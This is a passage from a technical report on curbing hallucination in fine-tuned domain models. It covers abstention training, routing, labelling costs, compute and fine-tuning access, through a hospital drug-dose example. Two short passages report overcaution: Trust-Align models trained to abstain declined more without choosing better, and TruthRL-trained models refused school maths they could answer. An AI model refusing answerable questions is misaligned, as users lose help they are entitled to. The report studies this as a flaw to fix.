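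The same warning applies to a widely repeated comparison from *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review in which general models gave hallucination-free responses at a median rate of 76.6%, compared with 51.3% for medical models. The review suggests that narrow clinical data gives models strong priors about their inputs, while broader training leaves them better calibrated. That is plausible, but the figures don't come from matched pairs of models. The general group included leading commercial models, which would probably hallucinate less than smaller medical ones whatever the training data.

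*MedHallu* (2025) tested whether models could spot hallucinated answers to 10,000 medical questions. General models could outperform medical ones when they received the relevant knowledge with the question. This suggests that medical fine-tuning adds little when the facts are already in the prompt, though a model that detects hallucinations well may still produce them.

### Misleading images and questions

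Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MedVH*, tested how specialised models handle input they weren't trained for, which comparisons on ordinary questions can't show. They used models that answer questions about medical images, mainly chest X-rays. In one task, they swapped the correct image for an unrelated one, such as a picture of a retina, and let the model answer that the question didn't suit the image. In another, the question assumed a finding that the image didn't show. The table covers two general models (GPT-4V and LLaVA), one medical model (LLaVA-Med) and one built for chest X-rays (CheXagent).

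| | GPT-4V | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with the correct image | 24.4% | 34.4% | 21.6% | 41.0% |
| Noticed an unrelated image | 97.8% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 15.4% |
| Right answer to a sound question | 18.6% | 36.6% | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Noticed a false assumption | 35.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 18.2% |
| Diseases in its reports that the image didn't show | 66.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% | 46.1% |

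CheXagent shows the same pattern as the hospital's model. It gave the most correct answers when the image and question were sound, and invented the fewest diseases when it wrote reports. But when it was given an unrelated image, it usually answered the question anyway.

Gu and colleagues conclude that medical models are often more prone to hallucination than general ones. Their data supports this when the general model is GPT-4V but not when it is LLaVA, which detected fewer unrelated images than either specialised model. GPT-4V's advantage may come from its size and broader training rather than from the absence of medical fine-tuning. It may also sometimes have been cautious whether or not the image matched the question, since it answered only 24.4% of questions correctly when the image did match.

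CheXagent rejected 96.4% of the researchers' wrong suggestions, but it was not being cautious, since it also rejected 76.8% of the correct ones. A test that counted only rejections of wrong suggestions would have ranked it near the top. Its own alternative to a wrong suggestion was right only 9.4% of the time, compared with 46.2% when it answered without any suggestion.

Specialised models are sometimes no easier to mislead than general ones. In the HIV study, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to some cases, such as a mention of a recent patient with another diagnosis. Average scores fell least for the medical model Meditron, by 0.04, and most for the general model NVLM-D, by 0.32. Meditron still made a mistake in one case after a remark about a drug that had caused pancreatitis, wrongly naming pancreatitis as the main side effect of a different treatment.

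### Mixing in general data and merging models

Adding general text to the domain data is the most direct way to protect knowledge such as the tax rule. Doll and colleagues cite a legal model whose developers mixed in a small share of general data to reduce forgetting, and an experiment showing that replaying earlier training data preserves earlier abilities during continued pre-training. Too much general data slows learning of the new field, and they also cite a formula for the best ratio of general to domain text. About a seventh of the training examples for the final HuatuoGPT-3 models came from other fields, but the main results don't isolate their effect.

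General data may help a model retain old facts more than it helps the model abstain. If the data contains only answerable questions, the model gets no practice in declining to answer. In Shen's experiment, replay preserved much more abstention than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the models still answered between a fifth and a half of the unanswerable questions.

A developer can also merge the specialised model with the original. Doll and colleagues used spherical interpolation, which blends two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line:

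merged weights = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × w_original + sin(tΩ) × w_adapted] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors. Setting t to 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the adapted one, and the developer can choose a different t for each layer. The merged models showed no catastrophic forgetting (severe loss of earlier abilities) on general benchmarks. Doll and colleagues reported results only for merged models, so it isn't clear how much merging helped. They also didn't test whether the models still refused when they should.

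The hospital could apply either method without knowing which questions outside the model's domain its staff will ask. It would still need to test the fine-tuned model on general questions that the original model answered correctly.

### Adding unanswerable questions

The invented dose needs a different remedy because the model never had the right answer to preserve. The hospital could add training questions about made-up drugs, or real drugs the model hasn't learned about, with "I don't know" as the answer. MedHallTune includes roughly as many sound questions as misleading ones so that a model doesn't learn to reject everything.

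The two Trust-Align models in the *DeclineCraft* tests became too cautious. The training made them answer less often without making them much better at choosing when to answer. If they had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong, their accuracy on the rest should have risen clearly, but it rose only from 50.3% to 52.2% for the 3B model and fell from 60.5% to 57.4% for the 7B model.

Training a model to decline some questions can also make it decline questions it can answer, as happened with school maths in the TruthRL experiments. A hospital model trained to decline every tax question might also decline dose calculations, because both involve numbers. The added examples should therefore include answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones.

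On AbstentionBench, general models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with unknowable answers, but on almost none of MediQ, a set of clinical questions with missing information. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model therefore can't assume that the original would have abstained when a patient's record was incomplete.

### Routing outside questions to a general model

A developer can send each question to the model best suited to it instead of training one model to handle everything. If the hospital used LoRA and kept the added weights separate, it still has the original model and can switch those weights off for questions about tax.

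Gu and colleagues ran the closest test of this idea. A general model received each medical image and question, checked for problems such as a mismatched image, and passed simpler questions to a specialised X-ray model. It then wrote the final answer from the specialist's replies. With either CheXagent or another X-ray model as the specialist, the combination resisted misleading input better than the best single model. The experiment covered errors within medical imaging, not questions from other professions, and the general model also rewrote questions and checked results in addition to routing.

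A router will also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions fall outside the hospital's field, and the specialised model gets 50 of those wrong while the general model gets 20 wrong. A router that sends 90 of the 100 to the general model would cut the expected number of wrong answers from 50 to 23. If it also sends 45 drug questions there by mistake, and the general model gets 20% of such questions wrong while the specialised model gets 10% wrong, it adds four or five errors. Routing would still be worthwhile here, but less so if outside questions were rare.

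Routing by topic also doesn't help with the question about the rare drug. The question is plainly medical, so the router would send it to the specialised model, which would invent a dose. Sending it to a larger general model might not help either, because *Abstain-R1* found that stronger reasoning models aren't consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

Retrieval could supply the dose if the hospital's search system finds the drug's label. But in the HIV study, giving MedGemma excerpts from clinical guidelines slightly lowered its scores overall, often because the excerpts didn't contain the answer. When the researchers excluded questions that the models had labelled as unanswerable from the guidelines, retrieval improved MedGemma's answers on standard patient questions but still made them worse on basic facts and complex cases.

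## What human labels and curated domain data cost

Most of the remedies described so far depend on someone knowing which statements are true. Labeling answers for accuracy costs more than labeling them for style. Raters can decide which of two answers reads better just by reading them, but to decide which is more accurate, they have to split each answer into claims, look up every claim, and know the field well enough to understand what they find.

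### Checking one answer

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) recorded the cost of this work in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for short biographies and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. Each answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. They scored claims rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 claims each, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims.

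InstructGPT first split each biography into claims. Freelancers then corrected the result, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other freelancers, who had fact-checking experience and had passed a two-hour test, looked up each claim. The pay was $15–25 an hour, and a biography with 26–41 claims cost $4, or 10–15 cents a claim. At those hourly rates, $4 paid for 10–16 minutes of work. Google DeepMind's raters verified about 25 sentences an hour in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. At that speed, they would have needed 15–24 minutes for biographies of this length.

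Two biographies written by ChatGPT total about 310 words, which most people can read in under two minutes. At $20 an hour, paying someone to say which one they prefer would cost about 60 cents, while paying them to fact-check both would cost $8.

Checking is slow partly because raters must often reject a claim on the grounds that no source mentions it. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity's search-based system and found seven that a rater could reject only after reading a whole page. One was that the actress Julia Faye had a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), a role mentioned on neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's. Raters also can't save time by checking only the opening lines, because all three systems tested made more errors later in a biography.

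Biographies are also easy to check. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the assumptions behind it: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions don't hold in medicine. Two guidelines may recommend different treatments, a wrong dose does far more harm than a wrong approval date, and judging whether a trial supports a claim about a particular patient can require a clinician. The freelancers needed only Wikipedia to check biographies, but checking the hospital model's answer about a rare metabolic disease would require medical training.

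### Buying preference data

Companies often buy preference data from vendors that recruit and manage the raters. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer throws away more of the early batches because it and the vendor are still correcting the instructions. By week four or five, the buyer hopes to see the model improving. If each batch costs the same and the buyer discards the first two, each usable batch effectively costs 50% more. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

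Buyers can't easily stockpile comparison data, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Fresh answers also matter for reducing hallucination, because models know different facts and invent different things. A comparison that penalises an old model's made-up citation may be of little use in correcting a new model's errors. The buyer therefore needs a working model and a tested training pipeline before the first batch arrives. In the last weeks of its contract, a team new to RLHF may still be paying to compare answers from a model it doesn't trust.

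Example answers for supervised fine-tuning stay useful longer, since developers can train any base model on them. Examples that teach a model to abstain are an exception, because developers have to retest the questions on each new model to find which ones it can't answer.

Vendors have a limited supply of good raters and favour customers with large budgets, well-known names or the prospect of bigger orders. New customers may have to wait, and buyers of maths or coding data have to book weeks ahead. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data, which may partly explain why outsiders know so little about how companies collect it. His account is one practitioner's view of a fast-changing market, and he gives no price per comparison.

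### What raters and experts charge

Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimates that general work in the US paid an average of $31 an hour in early 2026. Mercor supplies human experts to AI companies and has an interest in attracting applicants, but it took the estimate from listings on outside job sites. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 an hour for December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates for all kinds of work, including specialist roles. Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, an article from the payroll company Deel, reports that 30.3% of AI trainers earn $15–20 an hour and 6.1% earn $100 or more.

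Rates for professionals vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates the median rate each platform advertised in each field. These were the lowest and highest medians on December 4, 2026.

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
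| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance combined ran from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports an offer of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. These are all advertised rates. A platform may fill few of its best-paid roles, and a high rate doesn't guarantee many hours of work.

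The AI company also pays the vendor's margin. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, from financial documents, that the vendor Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $560 million, came from a handful of companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The documents don't separate labels for truthfulness from other work, such as coding tasks, so the total shows the size of the market rather than the price of reducing hallucination.

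In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of that report, 茄子 (2026) writes that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. At that rate, a customer would pay about $1.50 for every dollar a rater earns.

Vendors' descriptions of their workforce need more caution than their financial accounts. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), a funding announcement by Mercor's chief executive, refers to more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid" to train models. If Mercor had divided two-thirds of its half-year revenue among five million people, each would have received about $80. Most of the network must do little or no paid work, and its size is almost no help in estimating how many qualified doctors are free to start next week.

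### A labelling budget

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons in which the rater checks facts. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work. The table shows how the cost grows, using $30 an hour for a general rater and $300 for an expensive expert. Each row adds to the one above it.

| | At $30 an hour | At $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per comparison | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| A second rater for every comparison | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
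| A vendor that keeps a third of the price | $225,000 | $2,250,000 |
| A fifth of the data discarded and replaced | about $281,000 | about $2.8 million |

If the raters judged only taste, at two minutes each, the first row would be $10,000 for general raters.

With one rater per comparison and the same vendor margin, a $500,000 contract would buy about 44,000 fact-checked comparisons from general raters at $30 an hour, but only 4,400 from specialists at $300. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, so a developer could match that scale on this budget only with general raters.

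Fifteen minutes is also optimistic. At the pace of Google DeepMind's raters, two ten-sentence answers take 48 minutes, which raises the first row to $240,000 and $2.4 million. Ranking more answers per prompt reduces the time per comparison. A rater who checks four answers to the same question spends 96 minutes and produces six comparisons, or 16 minutes each. Those six contain less information than six comparisons on different questions would, but the rater has also marked 40 sentences as true or false. The developer can use those marks directly in a factuality reward.

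The developer can save more by reserving experts for the questions that need them. If a tenth of the comparisons go to experts at $300 an hour and the rest to general raters at $30, the first row costs $142,500, less than a fifth of the cost of using experts for every comparison. Someone still has to sort the questions correctly, and a general rater may not notice that a plausible sentence about kidney function needs a doctor to check it.

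### Building and renewing a domain dataset

A dataset for domain fine-tuning also needs expert time, but much of the work comes before an expert sees it. The hospital that wanted 50,000 questions and answers about drugs is an example.

The hospital first needs the right to use the material. A subscription that lets pharmacists read a commercial drug database may not let the hospital train a model on it, and the hospital needs separate permission if it plans to share the data or the finished model. If an outside vendor writes some of the questions, the contract has to cover training and any planned sharing too.

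Questions taken from real cases also contain patient data. In the United States, hospitals can comply with the health privacy law, HIPAA, by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and record numbers. Automatic tools catch many of these identifiers, but a rare diagnosis can identify a patient without them. A model can also repeat passages from records it was trained on, even after those records are deleted from the dataset.

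The team then has to clean the data. Two departments may have recorded different answers to the same question, one giving a dose per day and the other a dose per kilogram. The team has to resolve such conflicts, remove duplicates, and keep near-copies of the test questions out of the training data, because those copies would make the model seem to have learned more than it has.

Experts then review the answers. At three minutes each, 50,000 answers take 2,500 hours, or $250,000 at $100 an hour. Cheaper staff can compare an answer with a drug label, but they can't always tell when the label leaves out something a prescriber needs to know. Sarah Gumpinger, whose company builds AI feedback for people training in professions such as law and accounting, told Cunningham that her team had underestimated this part. The team needed fairly senior specialists to work with the developers, and sometimes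 hired 25 to 50 people at the right skill level to write sample responses for a single exercise.

Before training, the hospital should also ask the model every question to see which facts it already knows, because teaching it many unknown facts can damage its recall of known ones. Gekhman and colleagues generated 170 answers per question, which would mean 8.5 million short answers for this dataset. The answer key already exists, so grading them takes machine time but few extra wages. But the hospital has to repeat the test whenever it switches to a new base model.

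A curated dataset needs updating for as long as it is used. If a tenth of the hospital's 50,000 answers change each year because of new guidelines, safety warnings or drug approvals, reviewing those 5,000 costs $25,000 a year at the same rate. This assumes that the hospital recorded the source and date of every answer. Without that record, its pharmacists would have to review all 50,000 to find the outdated ones. A legal publisher has the same problem when a court overturns a precedent that hundreds of its examples rely on. After correcting the dataset, the owner also has to pay to train the model again, whereas a retrieval system needs only the new document.

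To build HealthBench, a test of written medical answers, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. A criterion might add points for advising emergency care or subtract them for naming an unsafe dose. If each took five minutes to write and check, the work would take about 4,000 hours of physician time, or $400,000 at $100 an hour.

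That is more than many comparison datasets cost, but criteria last longer. Physicians write them once, and a grading model can then apply them to any number of answers from any model. Criteria lose value only when medical knowledge changes, whereas comparisons between two answers lose value each time the model changes. A developer with a limited budget for experts therefore has good reason to spend it on criteria rather than comparisons, at least for questions it expects to reuse. Physicians still have to check a sample of the grading model's decisions, because it will sometimes misapply the criteria.

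### AI feedback as a cheaper label

In AI feedback, a model judges the answers instead of a person. Lambert says many new teams now rely on it, or on ready-made reward models, to avoid collecting human preferences from scratch. The leading companies haven't made public how they divide the work between AI and human raters.

An AI judge costs far less than human raters. If it reads a prompt and two answers totaling 1,500 tokens and writes a 500-token verdict, each comparison costs 2 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so 10,000 comparisons cost $200. If the judge also looks up 20 sentences per comparison, with a one-cent search, 2,000 tokens of results and a 100-token verdict for each sentence, the total rises to about $4,500. General raters would cost $75,000 for the same 10,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each.

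An early automated checker saved less money but replaced people entirely for one task. Min and colleagues used it to score 6,500 biographies by 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 with human raters at $4 each. They report an error rate below 2%, but this measures how close the checker came to a system's overall score, not how often it judged a claim correctly. If 60 of 100 claims are true, and a checker rejects ten of those and accepts ten false ones, its overall score is still correct at 60%, although it has mislabelled a fifth of the claims. Such mistakes cancel out in a benchmark but do harm in training, because the model is rewarded for each of the ten false claims.

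An AI judge can still be more accurate than a single human rater. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was 88% accurate and a single rater was 75% accurate. A majority vote of three such raters would be about 84% accurate if their mistakes were independent, but it would cost three times as much as one rater. For claims that anyone can look up, a developer on a tight budget would probably get better labels from the AI.

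However, an AI judge's mistakes are less likely to be independent than those of human raters. If one doctor in ten misremembers a dose, the other nine outvote the error across a large dataset. An AI judge that has learned an outdated dose may approve it every time, and training will then reinforce the error. Asking the same judge again doesn't help much, and a second model trained on similar text may share the false belief. If the model being trained came from the same developer or learned from the same sources, these are also the errors it is most likely to make already. AI judges can also share human raters' bias towards long or confident answers.

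Search corrects some of these errors but introduces errors from the source. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the rest of the web, and found that three were true. A judge limited to Wikipedia would have penalised the model for those three. The problem might be worse in a field where the best references are behind a paywall.

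When AI writes the examples as well as grading them, the examples can be too predictable. Gumpinger told Cunningham that this happened when her team trained its feedback system on AI-written student responses, even when the prompt asked for typical student mistakes. The AI was in effect reviewing itself, she said. A hospital that has a model write its own test questions could similarly miss the misspelled drug names and incomplete histories that its staff type.

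Mercor's sales rose sharply while cheap AI judges were widely available, which suggests that AI feedback hasn't removed the need for human experts. But the company also sells evaluations and other training tasks, so its revenue could grow even if AI took over most preference labelling. Cunningham expects automation to put the most pressure on basic labelling and expects expert judgement to last longer, which fits the large gap between their prices.

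Combining an AI judge with expert review is usually the better value. If an AI judge with search labels all 10,000 comparisons for $4,500, experts can recheck a random 5% in 125 hours, which costs $37,500 at $300 an hour. The total is $42,000, compared with $750,000 for experts alone. In those 500 comparisons, the experts would almost certainly see an error that affects one case in 50. They would probably miss one that affects a single rare drug, so the developer should also send them the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

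## Compute, access to weights, and who can afford to train

Renting computers is usually the cheapest part of supervised fine-tuning. A hospital that wants to train a small model on 50,000 questions about drugs could pay about $13 for computing and roughly $250,000 for pharmacists to review the answers. Reinforcement learning needs far more computing. Even organizations with enough money can't fine-tune every model, since OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for its customers.

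### How much memory training needs

To run a model with 8 billion parameters, a graphics processor (GPU) has to hold 16 GB of weights, at two bytes each. Training all of those weights takes eight times as much memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam, a popular algorithm for updating weights:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
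- 2 bytes for its gradient, which records how changing the weight would change the loss
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each update

That comes to 128 GB for 8 billion parameters. Developers can split this across several GPUs, but they also need room for activations, which must stay in memory until the gradients are computed. In one example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters needed about 60 GB for activations. Recomputing most of them when needed cut this to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

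LoRA saves memory because the original weights stay fixed and need no gradients or running averages. At rank 1, it adds about 3 million values to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A rank-8 LoRA therefore adds about 24 million, which take up 0.4 GB at 16 bytes each. *QLoRA* (2023) saved more memory by storing each fixed weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so 8 billion of them fit in about 4 GB.

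In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the actual memory use for Llama 3.1 8B as 8.7 GB with 4-bit weights and 30.9 GB with 16-bit weights. Activations probably account for most of the difference between these figures and the calculated ones, and they grow with the length of the training texts. When the researchers trained on long extracts from financial filings, the 4-bit version needed about 35 GB per GPU, even with only two texts on each GPU at a time.

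RLHF with PPO needs the most memory because it may hold four models at once. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the language model in training (the actor), the frozen copy for the KL penalty (the reference), the reward model, and a critic that estimates the expected score. Training updates the actor and the critic, so each needs the full 16 bytes per parameter. *HybridFlow* (2024) points out that the other two need only their weights.

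These are the totals for an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming that every model involved is the same size.

| Method | What it keeps in memory | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | Frozen weights and rank-8 adapters | about 4.4 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | Frozen weights and rank-8 adapters | about 16.4 GB |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | One model in training | 128 GB |
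| DPO | One model in training, one frozen | 144 GB |
| GRPO with an answer key and KL penalty | One model in training, one frozen | 144 GB |
| PPO | Two models in training, two frozen | 288 GB |

LoRA also reduces the memory needed for reinforcement learning. Switching off the added weights turns the actor back into the reference model, so the developer doesn't need a second copy. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) calls PPO with LoRA particularly appealing for models of about 7 billion parameters on a single GPU.

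A factuality reward can require more hardware than the model it trains. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model but used a pool of 70-billion-parameter models to extract and check its claims. At 16 bits, the weights of each 70-billion-parameter copy take up 140 GB.

### Why reinforcement learning takes longer

Training takes 6N operations per token and generating text takes 2N, where N is the number of parameters, according to a common rule of thumb that *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses. Suppose the hospital's examples average 300 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on them twice. The model would process 30 million tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about an hour on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Continued pre-training on the 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text that Doll and colleagues used would take about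 13 days per pass on the same GPU.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write answers before it can learn from them. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, but *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that writing takes more than 68% of the time in RLHF.

Generating an answer is slower than training on it because a model writes one token at a time. During training, the whole answer already exists, so the GPU can process all of its tokens together. During generation, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. A GPU that reads 3,200 GB a second can read 16 GB of weights 200 times a second, which limits a single answer to 200 tokens a second, however fast the GPU calculates. Generating many answers at once lets the GPU use each read for all of them. But the answers differ in length, so the GPU works on fewer and fewer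 as the short ones finish, and the next update can't start until the longest is done. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) presents a method for speeding up this last stretch.

In *LazyMem* (2026), a project on long-term memory for AI agents, supervised fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 22 minutes. Each run of reinforcement learning on the resulting model, with eight sampled answers per prompt, took 7.5 to 8.5 days. The method alone doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two stages did different amounts of work and the reinforcement-learning time includes regular testing.

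DPO learns from existing answers, so training doesn't have to wait for the model to generate new ones. A team with little hardware may therefore prefer DPO, but it would lose the chance to correct mistakes that the model starts making during training.

### What past and recent runs cost

InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats the compute figures that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their largest models, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

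| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO | 60 | 1.6% |

The PPO stage took 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but it was still cheap for a company that had already paid to train GPT-3. No one else could run it without GPT-3's weights. The percentages are a poor guide to current models because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from about 5.3 million sampled answers.

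Someone who starts from an open model pays nothing for its pre-training. Tinker, a hosted service that fine-tunes open models with LoRA, charges $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* for November 2026. Training on the hospital's 30 million tokens would cost about $13. It would cost $960 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the most expensive model listed, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

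Real business datasets can contain more text than their number of examples suggests. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used four customer datasets at Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Their prompts included long documents, so 5,000 examples came to between 28 and 116 million tokens, which would cost roughly $12 to $51 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B. On their own hardware, Wang and colleagues needed about 3 GPU-hours to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to label names in financial text, and 14 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

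The cost of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the length of the answers. In one maths experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sampled 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, or about 320,000 answers in total. With Qwen3-8B on Tinker, generating that many 500-token answers and training on them would cost about $170. At 8,000 tokens per answer, it would cost $2,700 with Qwen3-8B and about $146,000 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. These estimates leave out prompts, failed attempts and scoring. Scoring can be the largest expense, as Goodfire's estimate for search-based checks showed.

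### When LoRA is good enough

All of these prices are for training with LoRA, so they are useful only if LoRA works about as well as training every weight. Thinking Machines Lab found that it does on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, as long as developers add it to every layer, not just the attention layers. On datasets too large for the added weights to absorb, LoRA learned less efficiently.

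In reinforcement learning on maths, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. John Schulman's team at Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards carry. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so 320,000 answers supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters. The argument should extend to rewards for abstention, since a score with three possible values, such as TruthRL's, carries at most 1.6 bits per answer.

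A higher rank may even do harm. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard maths problems and found that results were stable at low ranks but collapsed between ranks 64 and 128. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse with the base version of the same model, but it tuned the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each rank. *Structure Over Scale* used a single random seed and the same settings for every rank, so the collapse may be due more to those settings than to LoRA.

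Supervised comparisons tend to find that LoRA does slightly worse than full fine-tuning. In 72 matched experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss every time. LoRA still achieved a median of 98% of the improvement, and did as well or better on the customers' own measures of quality. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts, cites an earlier result in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. That result came from 10 to 20 random seeds per task.

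It also cites work by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, where a high LoRA rank closed the gap with full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. Developers therefore have more reason to train every weight when they want the model to absorb a field's literature than when they want it to learn a format or abstain more often.

LoRA saves less time than memory. It needs about two-thirds as many operations per token as full fine-tuning because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights, but O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per training step. The two methods can also produce different models even when their accuracy is equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways.

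None of these comparisons measured hallucination. In Shen's experiments, LoRA damaged abstention almost as much as training every weight did, so the cheaper method isn't safe by default. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that both methods eroded general instruction following by about the same amount. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on the instruction-following test before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on customer-support data, it scored 0.73 with two passes through the data and 0.34 with eight. Its score on the support task held up, so a customer who tested only that task would have missed the loss.

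### Which models outsiders can still train

Fine-tuning a closed model requires its owner's permission because the owner doesn't release the weights. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7, 2026. In July, it also shut out customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job there. Existing fine-tuned models will normally keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

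The closure also ends a rare chance for outsiders to apply a factuality reward to a closed-weight reasoning model. Chris McKay of the news site Maginative reports that OpenAI let verified organisations train o4-mini with their own grader. A hospital, for example, could have written a grader that penalised wrong doses more than abstentions.

Business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, both as managed services, according to the software company Tessl. That doesn't establish that they can use reinforcement learning or train the newest versions. Both are worth checking before buying, because a fine-tuned older model may hallucinate more than an untuned current one.

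Open models offer the widest choice. These are some of Tinker's prices per million tokens. The service charges based on how many parameters a model uses for each token, which in many large models is a small part of the total.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, total / used per token | Reading | Writing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8B / 8B | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
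| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 117B / 5B | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.74 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594B / 17B | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B / 27B | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753B / 40B | $3.78 | $12.15 | $14.58 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8T / 104B | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 |

Customers write the training loop and the reward, while the service runs the GPUs and recovers from hardware failures. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* confirms that customers can also download their trained weights, so they can keep using them without the service.

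Four of the six models in the table are Chinese. Some members of the US Congress regard Chinese models as a security risk. If the government restricted them, a business that hopes for federal contracts might have to repeat its training on another model.

### Comparing the cost with retrieval

Retrieval needs no training run, but it makes every question longer. Suppose it adds 3,000 tokens of documents to each question and the provider charges $2 per million tokens for reading them. Retrieval then costs 0.6 cents per question. A $50,000 training run that made the documents unnecessary would pay for itself after

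$50,000 ÷ $0.006 ≈ 8.3 million questions

A company that answers 100,000 questions a day would break even in 12 weeks, while a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 a day would need almost 23 years.

The break-even point depends heavily on the price of reading tokens. It is about 85 million questions at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 million at its price for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. If the hospital counts the $250,000 it pays its pharmacists for labels, it needs about 42 million questions to break even at $2 per million tokens. Every $6,000 that training saves on building and maintaining a search system lowers the break-even point by a million questions.

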